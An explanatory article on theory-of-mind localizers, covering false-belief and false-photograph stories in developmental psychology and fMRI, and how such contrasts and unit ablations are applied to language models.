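# Theory-of-mind localizers for language models: what false-belief and false-photograph stories can show

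## Theory of mind, brain localizers and the units of a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others, and to predict behaviour from them. Neuroscientists use a short standard test, called a functional localizer, to find the parts of a person's brain that respond when that person thinks about other people's thoughts. Since 2024 researchers have given the same test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. They want to know whether these models have parts used for reasoning about minds, and whether a test borrowed from brain imaging can find them.

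When a language model correctly answers a question about what a character in a story thinks, the answer alone does not show whether the model has machinery specifically for reasoning about minds, has general machinery for following stories, or has memorised similar stories from its training text.

### The false-belief task

Leslie (1994) credits the term "theory of mind" to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who introduced it in 1978. People use theory of mind all the time because behaviour alone is ambiguous. In *Theory of Mind (Neural Basis)*, Saxe gives the example of someone checking a watch, who may be unsure of the time, late for an appointment or bored with the conversation.

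The best-known test of the ability is a puppet story. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) adapted it from an earlier design by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Three-year-olds tend to name the box, where the marble is. From about the age of four, children name the basket, where Sally last saw it.

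The story tests theory of mind because Sally's belief is false. Suppose Sally had stayed and watched Anne move the marble. She would then look in the box, and a child could predict this either by working out what Sally believes or by ignoring Sally and naming the marble's location. The two methods give different answers only when Sally's belief doesn't match the world. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (Saxe and Baron-Cohen, 2006) traces this point to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It also applies to a language model, which could keep track of every object in a story without representing anyone's beliefs about them.

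False beliefs are useful for testing theory of mind, but reasoning about them is only part of the ability. As Saxe notes, people have to expect one another's beliefs to be mostly true, or they couldn't predict anyone's actions. To pass a false-belief task, a child needs a concept of belief, but also language to follow the story, working memory to keep track of who was where, and enough self-control to hold back the tempting answer, the marble's real location. Psychologists call these additional abilities domain-general because people use them for many kinds of content. When Saxe and Baron-Cohen wrote, researchers still disagreed about whether people also have a domain-specific mechanism, used only for thinking about minds, and they turned to brain imaging largely to settle the question.

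### Functional localizers in the brain

A functional localizer finds the parts of a system that respond more to one condition than to a matched control. Researchers call this comparison a contrast. In people, the measurements usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels.

The language network, a set of regions mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, is a good example. In the scanner, participants read sentences such as "the speech that the politician prepared was too long for the meeting" and strings of pronounceable non-words such as "tuping", "prell" and "villpa". Both conditions show letter strings one at a time, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. Voxels that respond more to the sentences are therefore candidates for language processing, as opposed to vision or general alertness.

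Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, compared two reading speeds in 24 adults, showing each word for either 200 milliseconds or the usual 450. One fast run was enough to find the network, and it separated sentences from non-words better than the slower version. Within broad zones where language responses normally fall, the researchers selected the 10% of voxels with the strongest contrast between sentences and non-words in each participant. They could then measure how those voxels responded to other tasks.

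Neuroscientists choose the voxels separately for each person because the same function is not at the same coordinates in every brain. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare the problem to studying the Gulf Stream, whose path can shift by as much as a hundred kilometres, so an oceanographer has to locate it by water temperature or satellite image before taking a sample. The primary visual cortex lies along the same fold in everyone, but when anatomists aligned ten brains to a standard template, its position still varied. Averaging at fixed coordinates therefore mixes a region with its neighbours and blurs the response of both. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* more recently mapped over 9,900 people and also found similar general locations with great variation from person to person.

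A localizer also avoids a statistical bias if researchers use one set of data to pick the region and another to test it. Saxe and colleagues criticise the practice of searching for the voxel that best shows a predicted effect and then presenting data from that same search as evidence for the effect. Any noise that led to the voxel being chosen also inflates the result.

A localizer identifies a place to investigate but does not establish its function. Saxe and colleagues point to frontal and parietal regions that researchers can locate reliably but that respond across a wide range of tasks, so nobody should treat them as dedicated to one function.

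### What counts as a unit in a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. The dominant design is the transformer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for looking inside such models, describes the transformer's parts.

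Each block changes the vector in two steps. First, a group of attention heads copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In the Sally story, a head might carry information from the word "basket" forward to the point where the model has to say where Sally will look. Then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, whose elements are the neurons, and compresses the result to the original length. Both steps add their output to what was already there. Leaving out some scaling operations,

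$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $x^{l}$ is the vector that enters block $l$, $a^{l}$ is the combined output of the attention heads, and $f^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward network, which runs after the heads have made their addition.

Most localizer studies measure each block's output vector and count each of its coordinates as one unit. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) count 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 coordinates.

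A unit in this sense is one coordinate of the running total. Every block adds to that total, so a unit's value in block 20 includes whatever earlier blocks added to that coordinate. A unit is different from a neuron in the feed-forward network, and it is not much like a brain cell. A single unit or neuron also need not represent a single concept. Models appear to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

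AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the language localizer from human studies to language models almost unchanged. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words from those studies, and selected the units whose activity was most elevated for the sentences compared with the non-words. Selecting units by their responses is even harder to avoid in models than in brains. Two people share at least a rough anatomy, but there is no reason to expect coordinate 2,017 in one model to correspond to coordinate 2,017 in another that was trained separately.

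### Ablation, in models and in people

fMRI can show which regions go along with a task but, as Saxe and Baron-Cohen stress, not which ones the task needs. To find that out, a researcher has to interfere. Ablation means switching off chosen parts of a system and measuring what changes. If $F$ is some measure of the model's output, such as the probability of the right answer, and $o$ is the activity of the chosen part, then the effect of replacing $o$ with another value $\tilde{o}$ is

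$$\Delta F = F(\text{with } o \text{ replaced by } \tilde{o}) - F(\text{with } o \text{ intact})$$

In ablation $\tilde{o}$ is usually zero, or else the part's average activity.

When a model's internal values are open to researchers, they can remove any set of units with a few lines of code, put them back, and try a different set on the same questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues asked models to continue the phrase "The quick brown fox". Each of the five models they list continued with "jumps over the lazy dog" when intact. After the researchers removed the 1% of units most selective for language, Mistral-7B produced "fox" followed by a string of "fool". It finished the sentence normally when they removed the same number of units at random. Across ten models, removing as little as 0.125% of the units, chosen for their language response, clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks,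 while random removals of the same size had little effect. The theory-of-mind version of the experiment found signs of specialised units in only some of the models.

Zero is a crude replacement, though, because later blocks were trained with the values that a part normally produces, and zero may be far from any of them. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant part can therefore disrupt later parts that do matter, and that substituting an average disrupts them less.

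Researchers can't run such experiments on people, so they depend on strokes and injuries, whose damage is rarely confined to one region. Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues (2016), in *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage*, reported on only two patients whose shared damage lay almost entirely within one small area. Both failed to take another person's belief into account unless someone explicitly asked them what that person thought or would do. Electrical stimulation can shift brain activity temporarily, but it can't switch off a chosen thousand elements. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, used it to alter activity in a region that imaging had linked to judgments about beliefs.

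### Four claims

A sentence such as "this model has theory-of-mind units" can stand for any of four claims:

1. Some units respond differently to stories about beliefs and to the control stories.
2. Removing those units does harm.
3. The removal harms one ability and leaves others more or less intact.
4. That ability is social reasoning.

A difference in how units respond to false-belief and false-photograph stories does not imply that the model needs those units to answer; that requires separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that a strongly active element may have no effect on the answer, for instance because a later layer cancels it. Similarly, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that attention heads with readable linguistic patterns often prove dispensable. For a comparable case in people, *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication*,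 a review, describes a patient reported by Bird and colleagues in 2004. The patient's injury coincided with a frontal region that several theory-of-mind scans had picked out, but the patient showed no theory-of-mind deficit on any of a battery of tests.

Removing any part of a network reduces its capacity somewhat, so the harm from removing the localized units is informative only when compared with a baseline. The usual baseline is removing an equal number of random units. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a comparison with removing the units that responded least.

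Even when removing parts of a model harms a task much more than removing random parts does, the harm may not be selective. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task they identified the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that contributed most to the answers. For most tasks, removing this set lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. But removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other five tasks' sets with one method of choosing the parts, and by 5.4 points more with another, so the parts mattered for nearly all the tasks. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, which suggests that selectivity depends partly on the size of the parts removed.

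Language units have a version of this problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can no longer understand its input, so it fails any task given in words. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises a broader objection to earlier searches for a language network in models. Without a check that the damage is selective, the network might be crucial for the model's abilities in general.

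Even if removing units lowers scores on false-belief questions and on little else, the damaged ability may not be theory of mind. Saxe describes a patient, WBA, who failed false-belief tasks after frontal damage, but only when WBA knew where the object really was. When WBA did not know, and so had no competing answer to suppress, WBA performed normally. WBA also failed tests of self-control that had nothing to do with minds. A score on false-belief tasks alone would have suggested a loss of theory of mind.

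Researchers can just as easily misidentify what a unit responds to. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. Because the feature could also have represented bridges or famous landmarks in general, the researchers who found it had to show that its strongest activity occurred only for that bridge. A unit that is more active for false-belief stories might likewise be responding to people, to verbs such as "thinks", or to any situation in which an old description no longer fits the facts. The usual control, a story in which a photograph rather than a person's belief is out of date, is meant to rule out the last of these.

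## False-belief stories and their false-photograph controls

Psychologists invented the photograph control to study children. By the late 1980s they knew that most young three-year-olds fail the Sally story, but they disagreed about why. One explanation was that these children misunderstand the mind. They might think beliefs are copied directly from the world, so that a person could lack a belief but never hold a false one. If that were the whole problem, they should have no trouble with an out-of-date photograph, which has nothing to do with minds. *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989) tested this prediction. The work appeared as a journal article in 1990 under the name Zaitchik, and psychologists usually credit the task to that article.

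### Zaitchik's photograph task

Each child first took a Polaroid picture of a puppet and watched it develop, then saw the puppet shows. In one, Bert takes Rubber Duckie out of the bathtub, puts her on the bed and photographs her. Ernie then puts her back in the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph with its back to the child and asks, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?" The right answer is the bed. In the matching belief show, Walter leaves some marbles on a bed, and his mother moves them to a toybox while he is away. The experimenter asks where Walter thinks they are. In both shows, the child has to name the previous location and resist naming the current one.

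Children did no better on the photograph questions than on the belief questions. Three-year-olds answered 54% of the belief questions and 46% of the photograph questions correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. Four-year-olds scored 89% on beliefs and 67% on photographs. Five-year-olds, who did only the photograph task, scored 82%. Each group had only 14 to 18 children, but later experiments with new children had similar results.

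Those experiments also tested other explanations. One was that the children had forgotten where the object was when Bert took the picture. Zaitchik asked 27 four-year-olds where it had been, and 26 remembered, but those 26 still scored 72% on photographs, against 94% on beliefs. Another was that children did not work out what the photograph showed until after the scene had changed. Asking them before the change did not help. When the experimenter asked again afterwards, four-year-olds scored 55% on photographs and three-year-olds 19%.

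Zaitchik used a cardboard device called the "gizmo" to test whether the sequence of events was too hard to follow. The child put a toy into a tube and pulled out a rod, which let the toy drop out of sight. The child then put the rod back and added a second toy, which stayed at the top. Like the camera, the gizmo acted on one object and not on the other, but it produced a toy in a new place instead of a picture. Three-year-olds located the toys correctly 70% of the time and older children every time. The same groups scored 25% and 63% on photographs.

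Zaitchik concluded that beliefs may be hard for young children to reason about because they are representations, not specifically because they are mental. On this account, children assume that both beliefs and photographs are reliable. When one conflicts with what the children can see, they rely on what they see. They would have to unlearn the assumption separately for each kind of representation, and might do so sooner for beliefs because wrong predictions about people are more frequent and have worse consequences.

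The photograph task is a useful control because it makes many of the same demands as the belief task without mentioning anyone's thoughts. One of these demands is self-control. Saxe, Schulz and Jiang (2006) note in *Reading Minds versus Following Rules* that three-year-olds are more likely to pass false-belief tasks that require less self-control, for instance when they can answer with an arrow instead of pointing.

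Children may score equally well on the two tasks but find them hard for different reasons. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues gave both tasks to 66 three- and four-year-olds. The average scores were close to Zaitchik's, but 28 children passed one task and failed the other. The correlation between the tasks was only 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance.

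A second experiment, with 17 younger children and a drawing in place of the photograph, suggested a reason. About 53% answered correctly when they could look wherever they liked, and 94% when the experimenter made them look at the back of the drawing. Directing attention to the person with the false belief did not help in the same way. Perner and colleagues therefore think that children who fail with pictures are confused about whether the question concerns the picture or the real scene, while children who fail with beliefs do not understand that a person can be wrong about the world. Adults and language models may not share the confusion about pictures, but the result is a reason not to treat two tasks as equivalent just because their average scores match.

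### Autistic children and the photograph task

Autistic children often fail false-belief tasks at ages when other children pass. As The Transmitter explains, they might fail because the task is difficult in general. Researchers therefore needed an equally difficult task that did not involve anyone's thoughts, and Zaitchik's photograph task seemed to be one.

Leslie and Thaiss (1992), in *Domain specificity in conceptual development*, found that autistic children did very poorly on tests of belief but made few or no errors on comparable tests about pictures. Typically developing four-year-olds did better on beliefs than on pictures, according to a Macmillan textbook figure based on the same data. This reversal is more informative than the autistic children's scores alone, because if pictures were just easier than beliefs, both groups should have done better on pictures.

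Wellman et al. (2003) cite several other studies in which autistic children did badly on false-belief tasks but well on tasks about outdated photographs. *Understanding photos, models, and beliefs* compares autistic participants with participants who had intellectual disabilities but not autism. Most people in both groups passed tasks that used photographs and scale models as symbols, but the autistic group did worse on false-belief tasks. A general developmental delay would not easily explain that difference. However, these photograph tasks tested whether participants understood what a photograph stands for, which is simpler than understanding whether it is out of date.

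Even a difficulty specific to beliefs would not show that children are born with a mechanism for understanding them. In *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism*, Peterson and Siegal review 11 studies of deaf children. Those from hearing families generally did no better on false-belief tasks than autistic people of similar mental age. Saxe and Baron-Cohen report that deaf children who learn sign language from birth show no delay, so conversation seems to matter a great deal.

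### Two readings of the results

These findings support two different accounts of what a child gains on learning to pass the Sally story.

One account is that children develop a general grasp of representation, sometimes called metarepresentation. They learn that one thing can represent another, sometimes incorrectly, and apply this to beliefs, pictures, maps and signs. Typical children score similarly on the belief and photograph tasks, which fits this account, but the weak correlation between the tasks counts against it.

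The other is a capacity specific to reasoning about minds. Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, proposes a dedicated mechanism that represents a situation using four things: a person, that person's attitude, some part of the real world, and a description of it that may not be true. When a mother talks into a banana, for example, the child represents that she (the person) pretends (the attitude) that the banana (the real thing) is a telephone (the description). Replacing "pretends" with "believes" gives a false belief. A photograph has no attitude to anything, so the mechanism has no role in understanding it.

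Leslie's evidence includes the early age at which children understand pretence. In one experiment, ten children aged 26 to 36 months pretended to fill two empty cups, and the experimenter turned one of them over. All ten correctly pointed out which cup was "full" and which was "empty", though both had been empty throughout. If two-year-olds can represent another person's attitude to something untrue, three-year-olds may fail the Sally story because of its other demands. The photograph task shares many of those demands, which would explain why typical children find it hard too.

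Saxe and Baron-Cohen considered the autism studies the clearest evidence available before brain imaging for a capacity specific to reasoning about minds. They also describe an objection from Stone and Gerrans, who accept that people need self-control and metarepresentation to pass false-belief tasks but see no reason to add a third mechanism if these two are enough.

The disagreement affects what the comparison can detect in a language model. If a model used the same mechanism for beliefs and photographs, and used it equally in both sets of stories, the comparison would not detect it. The model might then reason correctly about beliefs without having any units that reliably respond more to belief stories.

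### Outdated photographs and false signs

Perner and Leekam explain in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false* that researchers inferred a mind-specific impairment from the autism results because they assumed the two tasks had the same structure, except that a photograph is not mental. But Bert's photograph is outdated, not false, since it shows Rubber Duckie on the bed, where she was when he took it. Walter's belief is about where the marbles are now, and it is wrong.

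Leslie, who favors a mind-specific account, makes the same observation. An old photograph represents a past situation. There is an error only if someone takes it to show the present, and that error is in the person's belief.

Signs and maps make a closer comparison because they are meant to show how things currently are. Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues (2013), in *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, give the example of a sign that points through the woods to a monastery until some children, while playing, turn it towards the golf course. The sign now gives the wrong direction for the monastery, just as Sally is wrong about where the marble is. To understand either story, a reader has to keep apart two incompatible claims about the same present fact, whereas Bert's photograph only requires keeping apart two facts about different times.

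Children's results fit this distinction. According to Saxe and Baron-Cohen, children's performance on beliefs correlates more closely with their performance on stories about signs and maps than with their performance on photographs. This gives some support to a narrower form of the general account, in which children may be learning how anything can misrepresent the present. Photographs may have been a poor test of that. The support is limited because signs also involve minds. People put them up to inform others, and a child could work out where a sign points by imagining a traveller who follows it.

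This also makes the autism results harder to interpret. Autistic children's success with photographs and pictures does not show that they could reason about a misleading sign, so they might have difficulty only with minds, or with anything that can be wrong about the present. Brain researchers later added false-sign stories to their experiments to separate these possibilities.

### The standard stories

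For brain scanning, researchers replaced the puppet shows with short written stories for adults. *fMRI item analysis in a theory of mind task* (Dodell-Feder, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2010) describes a widely used set of 20 belief stories and 20 photograph stories. Participants read each story for ten seconds and then had four seconds to judge whether a statement about it was true or false. In one belief story, Sarah leaves a pair of shoes under a dress and goes shopping, and her sister borrows the shoes and then puts them under the bed. In one photograph story, a traffic camera photographs a speeding black car, which is later painted red.

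Dodell-Feder and colleagues regard the two sets as matched in general difficulty, logical complexity and the need to suppress a tempting answer. In each set, half of the statements concern the belief or the picture and half concern reality, so a reader can judge many of the statements about belief stories without considering anyone's belief. In one story, Jeff, who is colour-blind, puts on a pink shirt instead of a white one, and the statement to judge is that his shirt is in reality pink. Nothing in that story changes after Jeff gets dressed, so not every item involves a change in the world.

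The control stories include maps and books as well as photographs, so some of the representations record the past while others are supposed to be current.

Studies of language models have used a shorter set of ten belief and ten photograph stories that Saxe's laboratory distributes. Dodell-Feder and colleagues suggested shortening the test by keeping the belief stories that produced the strongest brain responses and the photograph stories that produced the weakest. In a trial with two people, five of each were enough. Choosing stories this way makes a scan faster but does not make the wording of the two sets more alike.

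### A belief story and a photograph story compared

AlKhamissi and colleagues print one false-belief story and one false-photograph story from their set of ten each. In the false-belief story, the Garcia family leaves a game tied 3–3 because they expect rain to postpone it. The rain stops while they are on the subway, and the game ends 5–3. The statement to judge is "The Garcia family arrives home believing the score is 5-3", which is false.

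In the control story, fiction and non-fiction from the early 1900s depict a country's economic success. Soon afterwards, a plague strikes and the economy falls into depression. The statement "Early 1900s novels portray the country as experiencing economic wealth" is true.

| Feature | Garcia story | Novels story |
|---|---|---|
| Length of story | 38 words | 36 words |
| Change in the world | The game resumes and ends 5–3 | Plague and depression |
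| What is out of date | The family's belief about the game | The books' account of the economy |
| Test | Ten-word true/false statement | Ten-word true/false statement |
| People | A named family | No individuals |
| Verbs for the representation | "expecting", "believing" | "recorded", "portray" |
| Goals | The family goes home for a reason | None |
| Objects | A subway | Books |
| Topic | Sport and weather | Economics and disease |

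The first four rows show what the control holds constant. A reader would misjudge both statements by always going by the latest state of affairs, but could judge both correctly by always going by the earlier state, even without knowing what a belief or a novel is. Since this shortcut works equally well for both stories, comparing them should remove most of its effect.

The differences in the remaining rows are harder to dismiss, because a language model could use any of them to tell the stories apart. Topic is probably the least troubling. Other belief stories are not about sport and other control stories are not about economics, so a unit that responded to ball games would not respond more strongly to the belief set as a whole. With only ten stories in each set, though, a few topics could still be more common in one set by chance.

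The number of people mentioned is a more persistent difference between the two sets of stories. A false-belief story needs someone to hold the belief, but a story about an outdated map can have nobody in it. Some control stories do mention a person, such as the painter of an 1856 river scene in Cognitive Atlas' *False Belief task*. But Dodell-Feder and colleagues found that the number of people in each of their 40 stories was highly correlated with which set the story came from. They warn that a statistical analysis has trouble separating two features so closely correlated. A unit that responded to names, family words or pronouns such as "their" could therefore appear to respond selectively to beliefs.

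A unit could also respond to a mental verb, such as "believing" in the statement about the Garcias, without registering what the family believes or whether they are right. The grammar is less of a clue than it might seem, since "portray" also introduces a description that need not be true. Dodell-Feder and colleagues measured such features, including verbs of thinking and wanting, and found that they did not explain the brain responses. That is little reassurance about language models, which learn only from text.

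The control stories repeatedly mention photographs, maps and books, just as the belief stories repeatedly mention people. Because the localizer measures the difference in a unit's activity between the two sets of stories, a unit can appear selective for beliefs when it is only less active for words about pictures and documents.

Goals are closer to theory of mind. The Garcias go home because they expect a postponement, and explaining an action by what someone expects is part of reasoning about minds. But a reader could follow the sequence of leaving, travelling and arriving without considering what the Garcias are thinking.

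The test is meant to isolate a difference in how the reader learns the outdated content. The control story states outright what the books contain, whereas the Garcia story leaves the reader to work out what the family thinks the final score is. To do so, the reader has to notice that the family was on the subway when the game ended and infer what they could not have known.

Writers can remove many of the other differences. Schurz and colleagues quote a pair from an earlier imaging study in which Julia appears in both stories. In the belief story, Julia sees an ice cream van go to the lake but does not see it turn off to the town hall, and the reader has to predict where she will look for it. In the control story, Julia photographs the van in front of a pond before it moves to the market place, and the reader has to name its location in the picture. Both stories have a person, a van and a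 change of place, but "sees" and "look for" occur only in the belief story and "picture" only in the control.

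## What the contrast finds in the human brain

Around 2000, laboratories in several countries began scanning people who were thinking about other people's thoughts. Saxe (2024) recounts that the laboratories used different tasks, stimuli and scanners but all found essentially the same regions. The best known is the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on each side of the brain, above and behind the ear. The others are the precuneus and neighbouring cortex, on the brain's inner surface towards the back; the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface behind the forehead; and parts of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove along the side of the brain. Neuroscientists call these regions the theory-of-mind network.

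### The first comparison with photographs

Researchers agreed on where these regions are, but that did not settle what the regions do. The early experiments compared false-belief stories with stories about people whose beliefs were true. The temporoparietal junction responded strongly to both, and some researchers concluded that it was not specific to theory of mind. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, rejected that reasoning because readers think about true beliefs too, so a region for thinking about beliefs should respond to both kinds of story. A better control would use stories that don't involve mental states.

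In the first of two experiments, 25 adults read stories of about 36 words. Some were about false beliefs. Others required the reader to infer a hidden physical process, as when a pot of water sits on low heat all night and is empty in the morning. Both kinds took about six and a half seconds to read. In 22 of the 25 people, voxels at the temporoparietal junction responded more to the belief stories, and in 14 of them they did so on both sides of the brain. The same voxels also responded more to stories about ordinary actions that involved no mistaken beliefs, such as Jane taking a detour around a crane on her way to work, than to descriptions of objects.

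The belief stories still differed from the physical ones in two unwanted ways, because they had people in them and described something that did not match the world. The second experiment used photograph stories to control for the mismatch. The temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain again responded more to the belief stories, as did the precuneus, part of the right superior temporal sulcus and part of the medial frontal cortex. Participants took slightly longer to answer the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6), so the belief stories were not simply harder.

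In the seven people who took part in both experiments, Saxe and Kanwisher chose voxels using the first experiment's stories and measured the same voxels during the second. Activity rose 1.6% above its resting level for belief stories and 0.7% for photograph stories. Since the two experiments used different stories, the choice of voxels can't explain the difference. The photograph stories also raised activity, so these voxels respond more strongly to beliefs but not exclusively to them.

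Fourteen of the participants also read stories about what characters wanted and stories about what characters looked like. In one story about appearance, Emily is the tallest child in her class and grows up to be 6 feet 4. The temporoparietal junction responded more to the stories about wishes, but it responded no more to the stories about appearance than to a passage about the planets, so the presence of a character is not enough to produce the response.

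### Results for single stories

An average over a dozen stories can mislead, because one or two of them might produce a large response for some irrelevant reason while the rest produce none. Most imaging studies check only whether a result would hold for other people, not whether it would hold for other stories. Dodell-Feder and colleagues checked both, using scans of 62 adults who read the 20 belief and 20 photograph stories. They averaged the response to each story across people, then tested whether the belief stories as a group differed from the photograph stories by more than the stories within each group differed among themselves.

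Every region of the theory-of-mind network passed this test. Several other regions, including the left temporal pole and the left inferior frontal gyrus, appeared in the usual analysis across people but failed the test across stories. Their response may have depended on a few stories.

Responses to the two kinds of story still overlapped. In the right temporoparietal junction, the story of Sarah's borrowed shoes produced the strongest response of any belief story (0.45 in the study's units), and the story of colour-blind Jeff the weakest (−0.06). The strongest photograph story, about a speeding car that is later painted red, scored 0.24, well above the story about Jeff. The differences among belief stories were reliable. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random groups, the belief stories that produced a strong response in one group tended to do so in the other,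 with an average correlation of 0.81.

Dodell-Feder and colleagues then tried to predict each region's response from 19 features of the stories and from whether each story was about a belief or a photograph. The features included length, reading difficulty, the number of people, verbs of thinking and wanting, and readers' ratings of how far the story made them think about someone's thoughts. The statistical procedure added whichever predictor most improved the fit and dropped any that no longer improved it.

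The type of story was the only remaining predictor for the temporoparietal junction, where it accounted for 47% of the variation in response between stories on the right side and 33% on the left. The best predictor was the number of people for the precuneus (52%), the ratings of thinking about thoughts for the back of the right superior temporal sulcus (45%), and the number of words for the right temporal pole (26%). Nothing predicted the response of the medial prefrontal cortex.

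However, belief stories mention more people, and when two predictors overlap, the procedure attributes the effect entirely to the one that fits slightly better. The precuneus may therefore not be responding to people as such, and the result for the temporoparietal junction does not by itself rule out an effect of people. The descriptions of characters' looks in the 2003 experiment are better evidence on whether that region responds to people. No feature explained why the story about Sarah's shoes produced so much more activity than the one about Jeff's shirt.

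### Ten stories and nearly 500 people

The shorter version of the test, with ten stories of each kind, takes about nine minutes in the scanner. The best evidence that ten stories are enough comes from *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* (Dufour, Redcay and colleagues, 2013), which pooled scans of 493 adults who had done one of seven versions of the task, most with between 10 and 16 stories of each kind. The number of stories did not significantly affect whether a region could be found, or its size, position or strength of response.

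The researchers found the right temporoparietal junction in 94% of individuals, the precuneus in 91% and the left temporoparietal junction in 87%. They found the three parts of the medial prefrontal cortex less often, in 55% to 68%. A region counted as found if it had a cluster of more than ten adjoining voxels that each responded clearly more to the belief stories than to the photograph stories. The cluster also had to lie in a zone where the other half of the sample tended to respond.

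Ten stories are enough to locate a region in someone's brain, but they aren't a fair sample of everything people think about each other. Dodell-Feder and colleagues point out that even the longer set includes few true beliefs, wishes or emotions, and that its stories are not a random sample from a larger population of stories.

Dufour and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether autistic people respond differently. The 31 autistic adults in their sample had shown difficulties with theory of mind when making moral judgments in earlier experiments, but they did not differ from the other 462 adults in the size, position or strength of any region. The result held when the researchers matched 27 of them one to one with non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ. So a person can have a typical response to the contrast and still have trouble with social reasoning.

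Gweon, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2012), in *Theory of Mind Performance in Children Correlates With Functional Specialization*, scanned 20 children aged 5 to 11 as they listened to stories. The temporoparietal junction responded more specifically to mental states in older children, and children with a more specific response tended to do better on theory-of-mind tasks. This correlation comes from a small group and does not show that the specialisation causes the better performance.

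### Thoughts, feelings and appearances

If the localizer picks out regions for thinking about thoughts, those regions should also respond to thoughts in other material. Saxe and Powell (2006), in *It's the Thought That Counts*, used the belief and photograph stories to find the regions in 12 adults, then gave the same adults three new kinds of story about people. One kind described a person's appearance, such as Joe's large gut and thinning blonde hair. Another described bodily sensations, such as Sheila's hunger after skipping breakfast. The third described thoughts. In one, Nicky knows that only one flight is badly delayed that night and works out that it must be his sister's.

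The table gives the average change in activity during each kind of story, as a percentage of the resting level. Negative numbers mean activity fell below that level. The second column repeats how often the large study found each region.

| Region | Found in | Appearance | Sensations | Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right temporoparietal junction | 94% | −0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Left temporoparietal junction | 87% | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
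| Precuneus and posterior cingulate | 91% | −0.53 | −0.64 | −0.15 |
| Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex | 68% | 0.18 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Middle medial prefrontal cortex | 64% | −0.17 | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Ventral medial prefrontal cortex | 55% | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.06 |

The first three regions responded more to stories about thoughts than to stories about sensations, and no more to stories about sensations than to stories about appearances. Empathy is an unlikely explanation, because readers in a pilot test identified more with the characters in the sensation stories. The medial prefrontal cortex did not respond more to stories about thoughts than to the others, and Saxe and Powell think it has a broader role in thinking about people. The localizer therefore finds regions with different functions, and a response to the contrast alone is not enough to distinguish them.

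### Silent film and the language network

Brain responses to written stories might depend on their wording. Jacoby, Bruneau and colleagues (2016), in *Localizing Pain Matrix and Theory of Mind networks*, avoided words by showing people *Partly Cloudy*, a Pixar cartoon of under six minutes in which clouds make babies and storks deliver them. Observers had marked the moments that lead viewers to consider a character's thoughts, as when one character wrongly believes that his companion has abandoned him, and moments of physical pain, such as a crocodile bite. Seventeen people watched the film and also read the standard stories. The voxels that the researchers had selected with the belief and photograph stories responded more to the moments about thoughts than to the moments of pain, a difference that verbs like "thinks" can't explain. The difference was clear in the temporoparietal junction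 on both sides and less certain in two of the other regions.

The silent film also suggests that the theory-of-mind network is separate from the language network. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* examines both networks, using material closer to what people hear and watch in daily life than short test stories are. Its 43 participants first did the false-belief localizer. Activity in the language network tracked the linguistic content of the material, while activity in the theory-of-mind network tracked what the material conveyed about mental states.

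*Left-Hemisphere Cortical Language Regions Respond Equally to Observed Dialogue and Monologue* reports that the main language regions respond no more when two characters talk to each other than when one talks alone, so social content does not seem to affect how strongly they respond.

### Are the photograph stories too hard?

Participants in several studies took longer over the photograph stories, and Saxe and Kanwisher used this to argue that the response to beliefs wasn't due to difficulty. But in *False belief vs. false photographs*, Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011) argue that reasoning about outdated photographs is especially hard and puts a heavy load on working memory, whereas people get so much practice with beliefs that they can represent them efficiently. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction is known to fall as memory load rises. They suggest that the region is less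 active during photograph stories because those stories are demanding, in which case it need not do anything special for beliefs.

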